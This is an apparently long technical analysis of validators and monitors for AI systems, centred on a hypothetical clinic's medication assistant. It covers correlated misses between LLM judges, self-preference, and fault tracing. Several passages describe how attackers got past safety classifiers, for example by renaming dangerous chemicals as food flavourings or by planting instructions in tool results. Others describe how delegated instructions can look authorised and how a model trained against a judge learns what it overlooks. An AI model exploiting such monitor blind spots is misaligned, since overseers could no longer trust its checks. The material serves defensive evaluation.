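Attackers have exploited missing context in Anthropic's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an earlier system in which one classifier read the user's message and another read only the reply. Some attackers told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the reply looked harmless on its own. Anthropic then tested an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The lower rate is consistent with missing context having been a weakness of the old system, although two is a small number to judge from.

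Adding context can also make a validator worse. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the assistant wants to run. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a command it should block. It also removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic's engineers put both back, the classifier did worse on their test of overreaching actions. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it received only the commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

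After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, the main change Anthropic made was to give the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether code was about to go to a public or a private destination. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic never had access to, fell from 12 to 7 percent.

These results suggest giving a validator facts from the original source and withholding the arguments of the model it checks. For the clinic's validator, that means adding the medical facts that the data-flow map lists for it, copied from the record, and leaving out the specialist's reasons for recommending the dose.

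When Claude Code's main agent delegates a task to a subordinate agent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so anything it asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has a classifier check the task during delegation, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user wanted.

### Judges that favour their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model judges prefer their own medical answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one.

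A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If the others put it fifth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is +3. The average bias was +1.22 places, ranging from +0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations, the average was between +0.53 and +0.62. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does not remove the bias, since the judges favoured their own answers when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

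There is good evidence that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a competing one. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer, then replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from another model and measured again. Often the judge was about as likely to vote for the substitute, which suggests that it was unsure about a hard question rather than biased toward its own answer. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. Some judges still showed a clear bias, and most of the models tested are now old.

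Random error could also explain part of what Ansari and colleagues found. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers in the middle of the list on average. The panel ranked the two Qwen models' answers near the bottom, so random ranking by those models would raise their own answers, and the small effects found for them may be noise. Random error can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Some of Sol's rankings might still be right, but the physicians' review that could show whether they are was unfinished.

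The clinic has two model suppliers, so it can take its judge from the one that did not supply the medication specialist. This should reduce self-preference, though *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges also favoured models that behave like them. Models from different suppliers may also make the same mistakes.

### Right answers that a validator overturns

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model at a time as a judge, whose own answers were the key for marking other models' multiple-choice tests. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A cheap judge that checks an expensive specialist has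 this second problem.

The damage is greater when a model can rewrite an answer as well as reject it, as Barrak's critics could. Cai and colleagues collected older results in which models reviewed their own work without outside evidence. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent, and GPT-3.5's on common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent. Self-review raised GPT-4's success on a block-stacking puzzle from 40 to 55 percent, but feedback from a reliable external checker raised it to 87 percent. Current models may well review themselves better. A builder can limit the risk by requiring a validator to cite specific evidence, such as a line in the record, before an answer changes.

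### Anthropic's staged classifiers

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested was safer than the old system but cost 50 percent more to run. Their final design, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, works in stages:

1. While Claude writes a reply, a small program called a linear probe reads the model's internal calculations and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Claude performs those calculations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.
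2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

Anthropic ran this design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. Some of those flags may have been justified, so if nearly all the traffic was harmless, as seems likely, the false alarm rate was at most about 0.05 percent. The design used 3.5 percent as much compute as the old pair of classifiers. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1 percent of compute.

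Its miss rate is harder to state because nobody knows how many weaknesses the paid attackers failed to find. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the paid programme had completely broken an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage of this kind because the second stage clears most of them, but any dangerous action the first stage misses never reaches the second. The second stage can also clear an action that the first rightly flagged. In auto mode, the first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5 percent and missed 6.6 percent of the real dangerous actions. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent.

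### Retrying and training until the validator approves

Many systems send a rejected answer back to the model and ask for another. In the hard-question example without retries, 120 wrong answers reach patients and 520 questions go to a nurse. Suppose the system instead retries until an answer passes, each attempt has the same 60 percent chance of being wrong, and the validator's errors are independent between attempts. Every question then gets an approved answer, but 25 percent of approved answers are wrong, so 250 wrong answers reach patients.

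The problem is worse if the specialist can't answer some questions correctly. Suppose it always answers 600 of the 1,000 wrongly, in slightly different words each time, and each wording has a 20 percent chance of passing the validator. The chance that a wrong answer passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With unlimited attempts, all 600 eventually pass, and the patients are no better off than they would be without a validator.

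Retries can still be worthwhile if the model gets new information between attempts, such as the missing diagnosis, but the number of attempts needs a limit. When auto mode blocks an action, the assistant receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

Training against a validator has a similar but lasting effect. If a developer rewards a model for every answer that a judge approves, the model can improve its score by answering better or by learning what the judge overlooks, and the approval rate rises either way. For example, the model could learn to write longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may well have been more complete, but Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long responses kept high scores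 even when paired with unrelated questions. An engineer who keeps rewriting the specialist's instructions until the validator objects less often runs the same risk.

After such tuning, the validator's old miss rate no longer applies, because the model now makes different errors. The clinic needs a check that played no part in the tuning, like the attacks Apollo withheld. The pharmacist's monthly review against full records could be that check, as long as the company that assembled the system doesn't use the same cases to adjust it.

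### Where to check, and what to do with a flag

An input check can prevent wasted work, but it has to predict how the model will respond. In auto mode, a probe scans incoming files and web pages for planted instructions and adds a warning to any that look suspicious, so a false alarm does little harm. An output check can assess the actual answer, but if users see the answer as the model writes it, the check has to run at the same time, as Anthropic's classifiers do.

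Checks on actions matter most when a mistake is hard to undo. The experiments in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used an environment that rolled back any command the validator blocked and gave the agent the reason. A clinic could reverse a mistaken booking in the same way, but it can't recall a tablet that a patient has swallowed, so it should check advice on doses before sending it.

Blocking suits requests that the assistant should never fulfil, though it leaves the patient's question unanswered. Repair suits errors that the validator can identify precisely, such as a diagnosis missing from the summary. All other cases should go to a person, including any in which the validator has failed. One version of *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that screens water networks for attacks and faults, lets its fast screen dismiss an alarm as harmless only if a second check agrees, and a screen that fails to run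 always leads to a review. If the clinic's validator times out, the answer should likewise go to a nurse for review.

Human review is less dependable than it sounds. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to approve or reject an assistant's commands, and included one clearly dangerous command in each session. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent of those that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Still, one would expect testers to become less likely to catch a dangerous command as a session goes on if nearly every prompt is harmless.

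A nurse who receives only flagged answers has a better chance of catching errors, since nearly one in three flagged answers in the ordinary-question example is wrong. The nurse should see the relevant lines of the record and the reason for the flag, and needs the authority to change the answer. At four minutes each, 135 flagged answers would take nine hours, so the clinic has to staff the work or accept a validator that flags fewer answers and misses more errors. If no nurse is free, the answer should wait, because sending it automatically after a delay would amount to approving it without review.

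## Testing whether the checks fail together

If the clinic's validator misses too many unsafe answers, an obvious remedy is to add a second one. The reasoning behind this is the argument for defence in depth, which means putting several checks in series so that harm reaches the patient only if all of them fail on the same case:

1. Each check catches most of the bad cases.
2. The checks miss cases independently, so a bad case that gets past one check is no more likely than any other bad case to get past the next.
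3. The share of bad cases that gets past every check is therefore the product of the miss rates.

The pharmacist measured a miss rate of 15 percent for the clinic's validator. If validators with this miss rate fail independently, two would together miss 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 percent of unsafe answers, and three would miss about 0.3 percent. Testing each validator alone can't confirm that they fail independently. In the painkiller case, both validators would probably have missed the error, because the second would have had no more reason to object to the same summary than the first.

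### The joint miss rate of two checks

Suppose two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂. The correlation φ (phi) between their misses is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. The share of bad cases that both miss is

$$P = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the product that the argument predicts, and the second is the error from assuming independence. If two checks each miss 10 percent, the product is 1 percent, but a correlation of 0.4 between their misses raises the joint miss rate to 4.6 percent.

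Multiplying the checks' miss rates assumes that they fail independently, and a small correlation causes a larger relative error when those rates are low. If φ is only 0.1, two checks that each miss 10 percent jointly miss 1.9 percent, about twice the predicted 1 percent. Two checks that each miss 1 percent jointly miss 0.11 percent, about 11 times the predicted 0.01 percent.

### Two judges, and a judge with rules

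Yang tested the assumption on 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, such as deleting data or exposing a password. A check should have blocked 560 of them. One of the five checks was a layer of 174 fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus, with two versions of Opus sharing the work. Every check judged every action, so Yang could count how many dangerous actions two checks both missed. These figures count an escalation to a human as a catch:

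| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 |

The second judge let through nearly five times as many dangerous actions as multiplying the checks' miss rates would predict. The rules are slightly less accurate than Haiku, but when paired with Opus they performed almost exactly as predicted.

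To compare such combinations, Yang calculates a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". It is the number of independent checks, each with the combination's average miss rate, that would let through the same share of dangerous actions:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here P is the observed joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054, and ln 0.0518 ÷ ln 0.1054 = 1.32. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.1188, and ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.1188 = 2.06. An independent pair scores 2. A pair whose misses overlap as much as their rates allow scores 1 if the rates are equal and a little more if they differ. The second judge therefore added about a third as much as an independent check would, and the rules added as much as a full independent check.

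The other pairs followed the same pattern. The six pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, and all six had significantly correlated misses. The four pairs that combined rules with a judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13, and their misses were not significantly correlated. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek judge paired with each of the other judges scored 1.31 to 1.43 on the two sets of actions it judged.

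### How far the result for the rules extends

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent. Before running the test, he set the largest association he would treat as negligible. After correction for multiple tests, none of the four pairs could be shown to fall within that limit. For three of them, there was too little data to show this even if there had been no association.

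The actions came from three collections, and breaking the result for the rules and Opus down by collection gives a less tidy picture:

| Collection | Dangerous actions | Missed by rules | Missed by rules and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark on which the rules were tuned | 129 | 8 | 0 |
| Actions written later by the same project | 344 | 21 | 6 |
| Cloud services and infrastructure | 87 | 46 | 1 |
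| All | 560 | 75 | 7 |

The rules missed more than half of the cloud actions, but Opus caught all but one of the 46. In the largest collection, both missed six of the 21, and their misses had a weak positive correlation of 0.11. The correlation in the combined data is therefore near zero partly because the two checks do poorly on different collections. That difference helps protect a system that faces every kind of action in the test. A system whose actions all resembled the largest collection would get less protection, since pairs of rules and a judge scored only 1.66 to 1.82 there, with escalations counted as misses. Yang also developed the rules, and all three collections come from his project.

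He therefore ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky command-line snippets that another team had collected. Every check missed most of the snippets. The rules were still less correlated with the judges than the judges were with one another, but they were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

### Why a good check can add almost nothing

A check's accuracy when used alone did not predict how much protection it added to other checks. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 83 percent of dangerous actions, but only three (about 10 percent) of the 29 that had got past both Haiku and Opus. With all three Claude judges in place, 26 dangerous actions still got through, and the rules would have stopped 22 of those.

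An improvement to one check can be just as redundant. Yang tested an extra set of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting escalations as misses. But the extra rules stopped nothing that had got past any combination of three judges. All four judges already blocked almost every action the extra rules newly caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7 percent of dangerous actions by itself, but it stopped two or three that had got past each combination of three judges. One set of cloud rules can't show that extra rules are generally redundant, but it shows that a supplier can truthfully report a better validator while the clinic's patients are no safer.

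The results also depend on how escalations are counted. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, while the other checks escalated between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4 percent of the actions if an escalation counts as a catch, which made it look like the most accurate judge by far, but 9.8 percent if it counts as a miss. Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges stopped 21 more actions if escalations count as catches and 13 more if they don't.

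Yang lists five conclusions as reversing when he changed this rule, though some, such as the drop from 21 to 13, only changed in degree. In all five, counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most. The choice of rule still matters to a buyer. Counting escalations as catches is reasonable for the clinic if a nurse reads every escalated answer, though the nurse will miss some errors too. If escalated answers go to patients unread, they should count as misses.

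### Shared difficulty and shared flaws

Two checks can miss the same case because the case is difficult or because the checks have the same flaw. For example, two models may have learned from the same web pages that a drug is harmless. The clinic might fix a shared flaw by replacing one of the models, but the replacement will probably also miss a case that is difficult for every language model.

Software engineers studied this question long before language models, in work on N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program and the system compares their outputs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes the two main theoretical results, by Eckhardt and Lee (1985) and by Littlewood and Miller (1989).

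In the clinic example, suppose that 10 percent of unsafe answers concern patients with several illnesses, and that these cases are difficult for language models but not for a program that looks up each drug in a table.

| Type of case | Share of unsafe answers | Judge A misses | Judge B misses | Table lookup misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Several illnesses | 10% | 55% | 55% | 1% |
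| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Assume that the judges share no flaw and that, within each row, they miss cases independently. Their joint miss rate is still 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25 percent, over three times the 1 percent that multiplying the overall rates gives. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this happens whenever some cases are harder than others. If θ is the chance that a check of a given kind misses a particular case, two separately built checks of that kind both miss with probability

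$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It can't be negative, so in this model the joint miss rate is never lower than the product, and the two are equal only if every case is equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller let the difficulty of a case depend on the method. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. Judge A and the table lookup jointly miss 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.55 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent. Yang's cloud actions are a partial example, since they were hard for the rules and easy for Opus. The theory supports combining different methods at the clinic, but it can't predict which methods will have trouble with different cases.

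### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence in software. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs.

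Every version was right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led us to expect two or more to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

Some programmers independently made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but can fail with a computer's limited precision. Others checked for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programmers from both universities, so local teaching does not explain the shared faults.

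Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They reject a faulty specification as an explanation because an earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's problems. Bishop suggests that the program's structure may also contribute. The program combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition has no effect while another condition is true. Errors in different versions therefore tend to become visible on the same inputs. He thinks the program may be close to a worst case for this effect, so the tenfold excess may not be typical.

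In other experiments, most shared faults came from gaps or ambiguities in the specification, which every team had received. The clinic's summary creates a similar problem, because any check that relies on it misses whatever it omits, whoever built the check. Bishop advises considering diversity at a higher level, with protection that works in a functionally different way. For the clinic, that could mean a check that reads the record instead of the summary.

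### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues examined the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the smaller group, compared with 33 percent by chance. In the larger group, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

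One model from Google and one from Writer, an AI company, chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Different product names are therefore weak evidence that the underlying models are different. But agreement above chance does not prove a shared flaw, since unrelated models would also tend to choose the same wrong answer if it was plausible.

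Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another source of agreement, the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time and make errors independently will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of questions. Goel and colleagues measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce, and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models.

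Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty does not explain the trend. Goel and colleagues did not establish what caused it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued. However, Yang's judges are more recent and still missed many of the same actions.

The clinic therefore can't assume that validators from two different suppliers will miss different cases.

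### Majority voting

Some systems ask several models and take the majority's answer. The usual justification is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. This is another form of the defence-in-depth argument, which also assumes that errors are independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 language questions, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this to a number of effective independent votes:

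$$\frac{9}{1 + (9-1) \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time. In a simulation where the same judges made their errors independently, the panel was right about 94 percent of the time. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8 percent, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such question. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

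Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. On those questions, nine judges that reject the majority view may share a defensible reading, so some of the "errors" may not be mistakes. Comparing the panel with the best judge is also a stricter test than an operator's real choice would be, because the operator would need labelled data to know in advance which judge is best.

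In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) also found that a majority vote did worse than the best single model. They tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5 percent. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Fifteen independent voters with the models' average accuracy, about 75 percent, would reach a correct majority about 98 percent of the time.

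The vote is at a disadvantage partly because the weakest model, which scored 57.7 percent, counts as much as the best. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and conclude that the group as a whole knew the answers. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because with four options per question, 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

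Several of the hardest questions were about a document the models had not received. Voting cannot make up for a missing document, and neither could a panel of validators that had only the clinic's summary.

A vote is also a weaker safeguard than checks in series. If any one of nine validators can block an answer, an unsafe answer gets through only when all nine miss it, whereas a majority vote lets it through when five miss it. However, letting any validator block an answer causes more false alarms.

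### Why Yang's data cannot identify the cause

Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap between judges came from shared difficulty. For each pair of judges, he scored an action's difficulty by the share of the other checks that missed it. Comparing only actions of similar difficulty removed 31.8 to 61.8 percent of the excess in joint misses, depending on whether the rules contributed to the difficulty score and whether escalations counted as catches.

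More seriously, the score comes from checks that may share the pair's flaws. If all four judges wrongly rate a command as safe, the method will classify it as difficult. A remainder that difficulty doesn't explain may also exist only because the score measured difficulty badly. Yang therefore treats the share as unknown and does not take the remainder as evidence of a shared flaw.

He also tested whether disguised commands fool judges in the same way. Actions with encoded or indirect commands fooled two judges together less often than other actions did. But at most three joint misses involved such commands, so the test could detect only a large effect.

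Kohli avoided some of this circularity by using human disagreement to measure difficulty. On the main set of questions, this measure explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. With finer difficulty groups, it explained at most about a third of the gap on any set. This points toward causes that the models share. But the questions that are hard for models may not be the ones people disagree about, so difficulty could still explain more of the gap. An experiment that changed one possible cause at a time, such as the training data, would provide better evidence than either study.

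The clinic doesn't need to settle the cause before deciding whether a second check is worth buying. It can measure the joint misses directly.

### Testing the clinic's own checks

1. **Build one labelled set.** The pharmacist collects safe and unsafe answers and judges them against the full records. Nobody uses these cases to adjust a check.
2. **Decide what counts as a miss.** The clinic settles in advance how to treat escalations, and reports the results both ways if it is unsure what happens to them afterwards.
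3. **Run every check on every case.** Ordinary logs are not enough, because a second validator in live use never receives the answers that the first one blocked. Each result should include the version of the model that produced it.
4. **Count the joint misses.** The clinic compares the number with the product of the separate miss rates, and also counts how many safe answers at least one check stopped.
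5. **Report an interval.** A small number of joint misses is compatible with a wide range of true rates.
6. **Repeat the test in a new area.** A combination that works for questions about painkillers may fail for questions about pregnancy, as Yang's rules did when they met cloud services. The clinic should also repeat it when a supplier changes a model.

A narrow confidence interval takes the longest to obtain. Yang's seven joint misses in 560 actions are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 2.6 percent, and the two judges' 29 joint misses with a rate of 3.5 to 7.4 percent. The clinic sees about 20 unsafe answers a month. Even if two validators had no joint misses in a month, their true joint miss rate could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 unsafe answers without a joint miss, or 15 months of cases. Invented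 cases could speed this up, as long as they resemble the real ones.

Such tests cannot confirm extremely low joint miss rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. To show that two checks jointly miss fewer than one bad case in a million, a supplier would need to test about three million bad cases and find no joint misses. A supplier that quotes such a figure has almost certainly multiplied the checks' separate miss rates instead of measuring how often both miss the same case. Test results also do not apply to attackers who adapt to the checks unless the tests included such attackers.

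### Are partly dependent checks still worth having?

However, two checks can prevent harm even when they are far from independent. In Yang's test, adding Haiku to Opus cut the number of dangerous actions that got through from 59 to 29. Bishop reports that three versions of a program together failed about a quarter as often as a single version in one experiment, and about one-thirteenth as often in another. Knight and Leveson say their result does not mean that N-version programming is useless, only that it is less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts.

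The reply is right that a second check helps, but the clinic also has to decide what else to do about the errors that remain. At 20 unsafe answers a month, its validator lets through 36 a year. If a second validator had the same miss rate, and the two validators' misses were as correlated as Haiku's and Opus's, about 19 would still get through. If the misses were independent, five would. A clinic that expected five might reasonably stop paying for the pharmacist's monthly review, and would then have no way to discover the other 14.

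The second validator can also add false alarms. If each validator stops 3 percent of the 400 safe answers each month, the two together stop between 12 and 24, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Correlation helps here because the nurse has less extra work when both validators stop the same safe answers.

The clinic might get more protection for the same money from a simple lookup of each drug against the patient's record, even if the lookup missed far more unsafe answers overall than a second judge would. The lookup would have caught the painkiller error.

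## Keeping records and finding where a fault entered

Some unsafe answers will reach patients however well the clinic chooses its checks. When one does, someone has to find the step where the fault entered, which is possible only if the system was already keeping the right records.

### What the trace should hold

For each step, a trace should include the component's input and output, the model used, the reason the system chose that model and, for a validator, the verdict. The input is the easiest to leave out, because engineers may assume it is the same as the previous component's output. The orchestrator can shorten or add to that output before passing it on, so the trace should store both. In the painkiller case, the validator never received the record, and its approval would look careless to an investigator who couldn't see its input.

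OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, publishes *Gen AI*, a list of field names that is the nearest thing to a common standard. The table matches these fields to what the clinic needs.

| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it | Standard field |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received, with the instructions | Whether the kidney line reached this component | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions` |
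| Output | Whether the component dropped or changed something | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Model requested and model served | Which model to examine | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Component and its version | Whether somebody changed it before the failure | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Tool calls and their results | What the record store returned | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
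| Validator's verdict and explanation | What the validator decided, and on what stated grounds | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`, `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` |
| Settings such as temperature, which controls randomness | How to run the step again | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.seed` |
| Reason for the routing decision | Why this model answered | None |

The builder has to add a field for the routing reason, since the standard has none.

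A company can also follow the standard and still store very little. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers records of model calls, requires only the type of operation and the provider's name. It recommends recording which model served the call and makes the instructions, inputs and outputs "Opt-In". With the opt-in fields off, the clinic's trace would contain model names and token counts but neither the summary nor the answer, so nobody could discover the omission from it. The field names may also change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had not issued an official release by August 21.

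Developers can collect the text without rewriting every component. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, placed a small program between each system they studied and the models it called. The program forwarded every request and stored it with the response, without changing the agents' code. The researchers also stored a description of each whole system, including its components, their instructions and the code that connects them. The clinic would need a similar description of its own system to see that a setting withheld the record from the validator.

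### A trace is also a store of patient data

A trace this complete copies every patient's question and much of their medical history into the logs, which AgentLeak lists among the channels where data leaks. OpenTelemetry warns that the input and output fields are likely to contain personal data, and lets recording software filter or truncate them.

If the logging tool keeps only the first part of each message, an investigator who finds no line about kidney disease in the stored summary can't tell whether the summariser or the logging tool dropped it. The log should therefore mark every cut. If the log replaces the text with a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does, matching hashes would show that the specialist received exactly what the summariser sent, but not whether the summary mentioned kidney disease.

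For the clinic, it seems better to keep the full text, restrict access to it, and set a deletion date late enough for any harm to be discovered first, which takes months for some medicines. The trace could point to the exact version of the patient's record that the summariser read instead of copying it, provided the record store keeps old versions.

### The decisive error

Several components may make mistakes in the same run, so an investigator needs a rule for deciding which mistake counts as the origin of the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea of a decisive error. A mistaken action in a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the origin.

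In symbols, let τ be the original run and τ^(i,t) the run after correcting what agent i did at step t. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The origin is then

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} t \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z(\tau) = 1,\ \ Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

In the painkiller case, correcting either the summary or the validator's approval would probably have protected the patient. The summary came first, so it is the origin under this rule.

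Chen and colleagues instead blame the component responsible for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, which can be a different component. If a later component was explicitly assigned to catch the mistake, the run was still recoverable until that component missed it, so they blame that component. In the clinic's case, the result depends on the validator's instructions. If the validator had to make sure that the advice suited the patient, its approval is the decisive step. If it only had to compare the answer with the summary, the summariser remains at fault. The clinic and its suppliers should agree on a rule before they open the trace, because each company has an interest in a rule that puts the fault with someone else.

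Even experts find it hard to label where a fault entered. Zhang and colleagues had three people annotate 184 failed runs, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run. The annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and settled those by discussion. Annotators for Chen and colleagues' benchmark had a first-round agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Any accuracy figure for an automated method measures agreement with labels like these.

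### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program had assembled 126 of them, each as a team for one question, and the other was Magentic-One, a system that engineers had designed by hand. They tested three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error:

- The model reads the whole log at once and names the agent and the step.
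- The model reads the log step by step and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again, until one step is left.

The main tests used GPT-4o. These are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct final answer available to the model:

| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
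|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The often-quoted best results, 53.5 percent for finding the agent at fault and 14.2 percent for finding the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent, but on average it found the step less often than guessing would.

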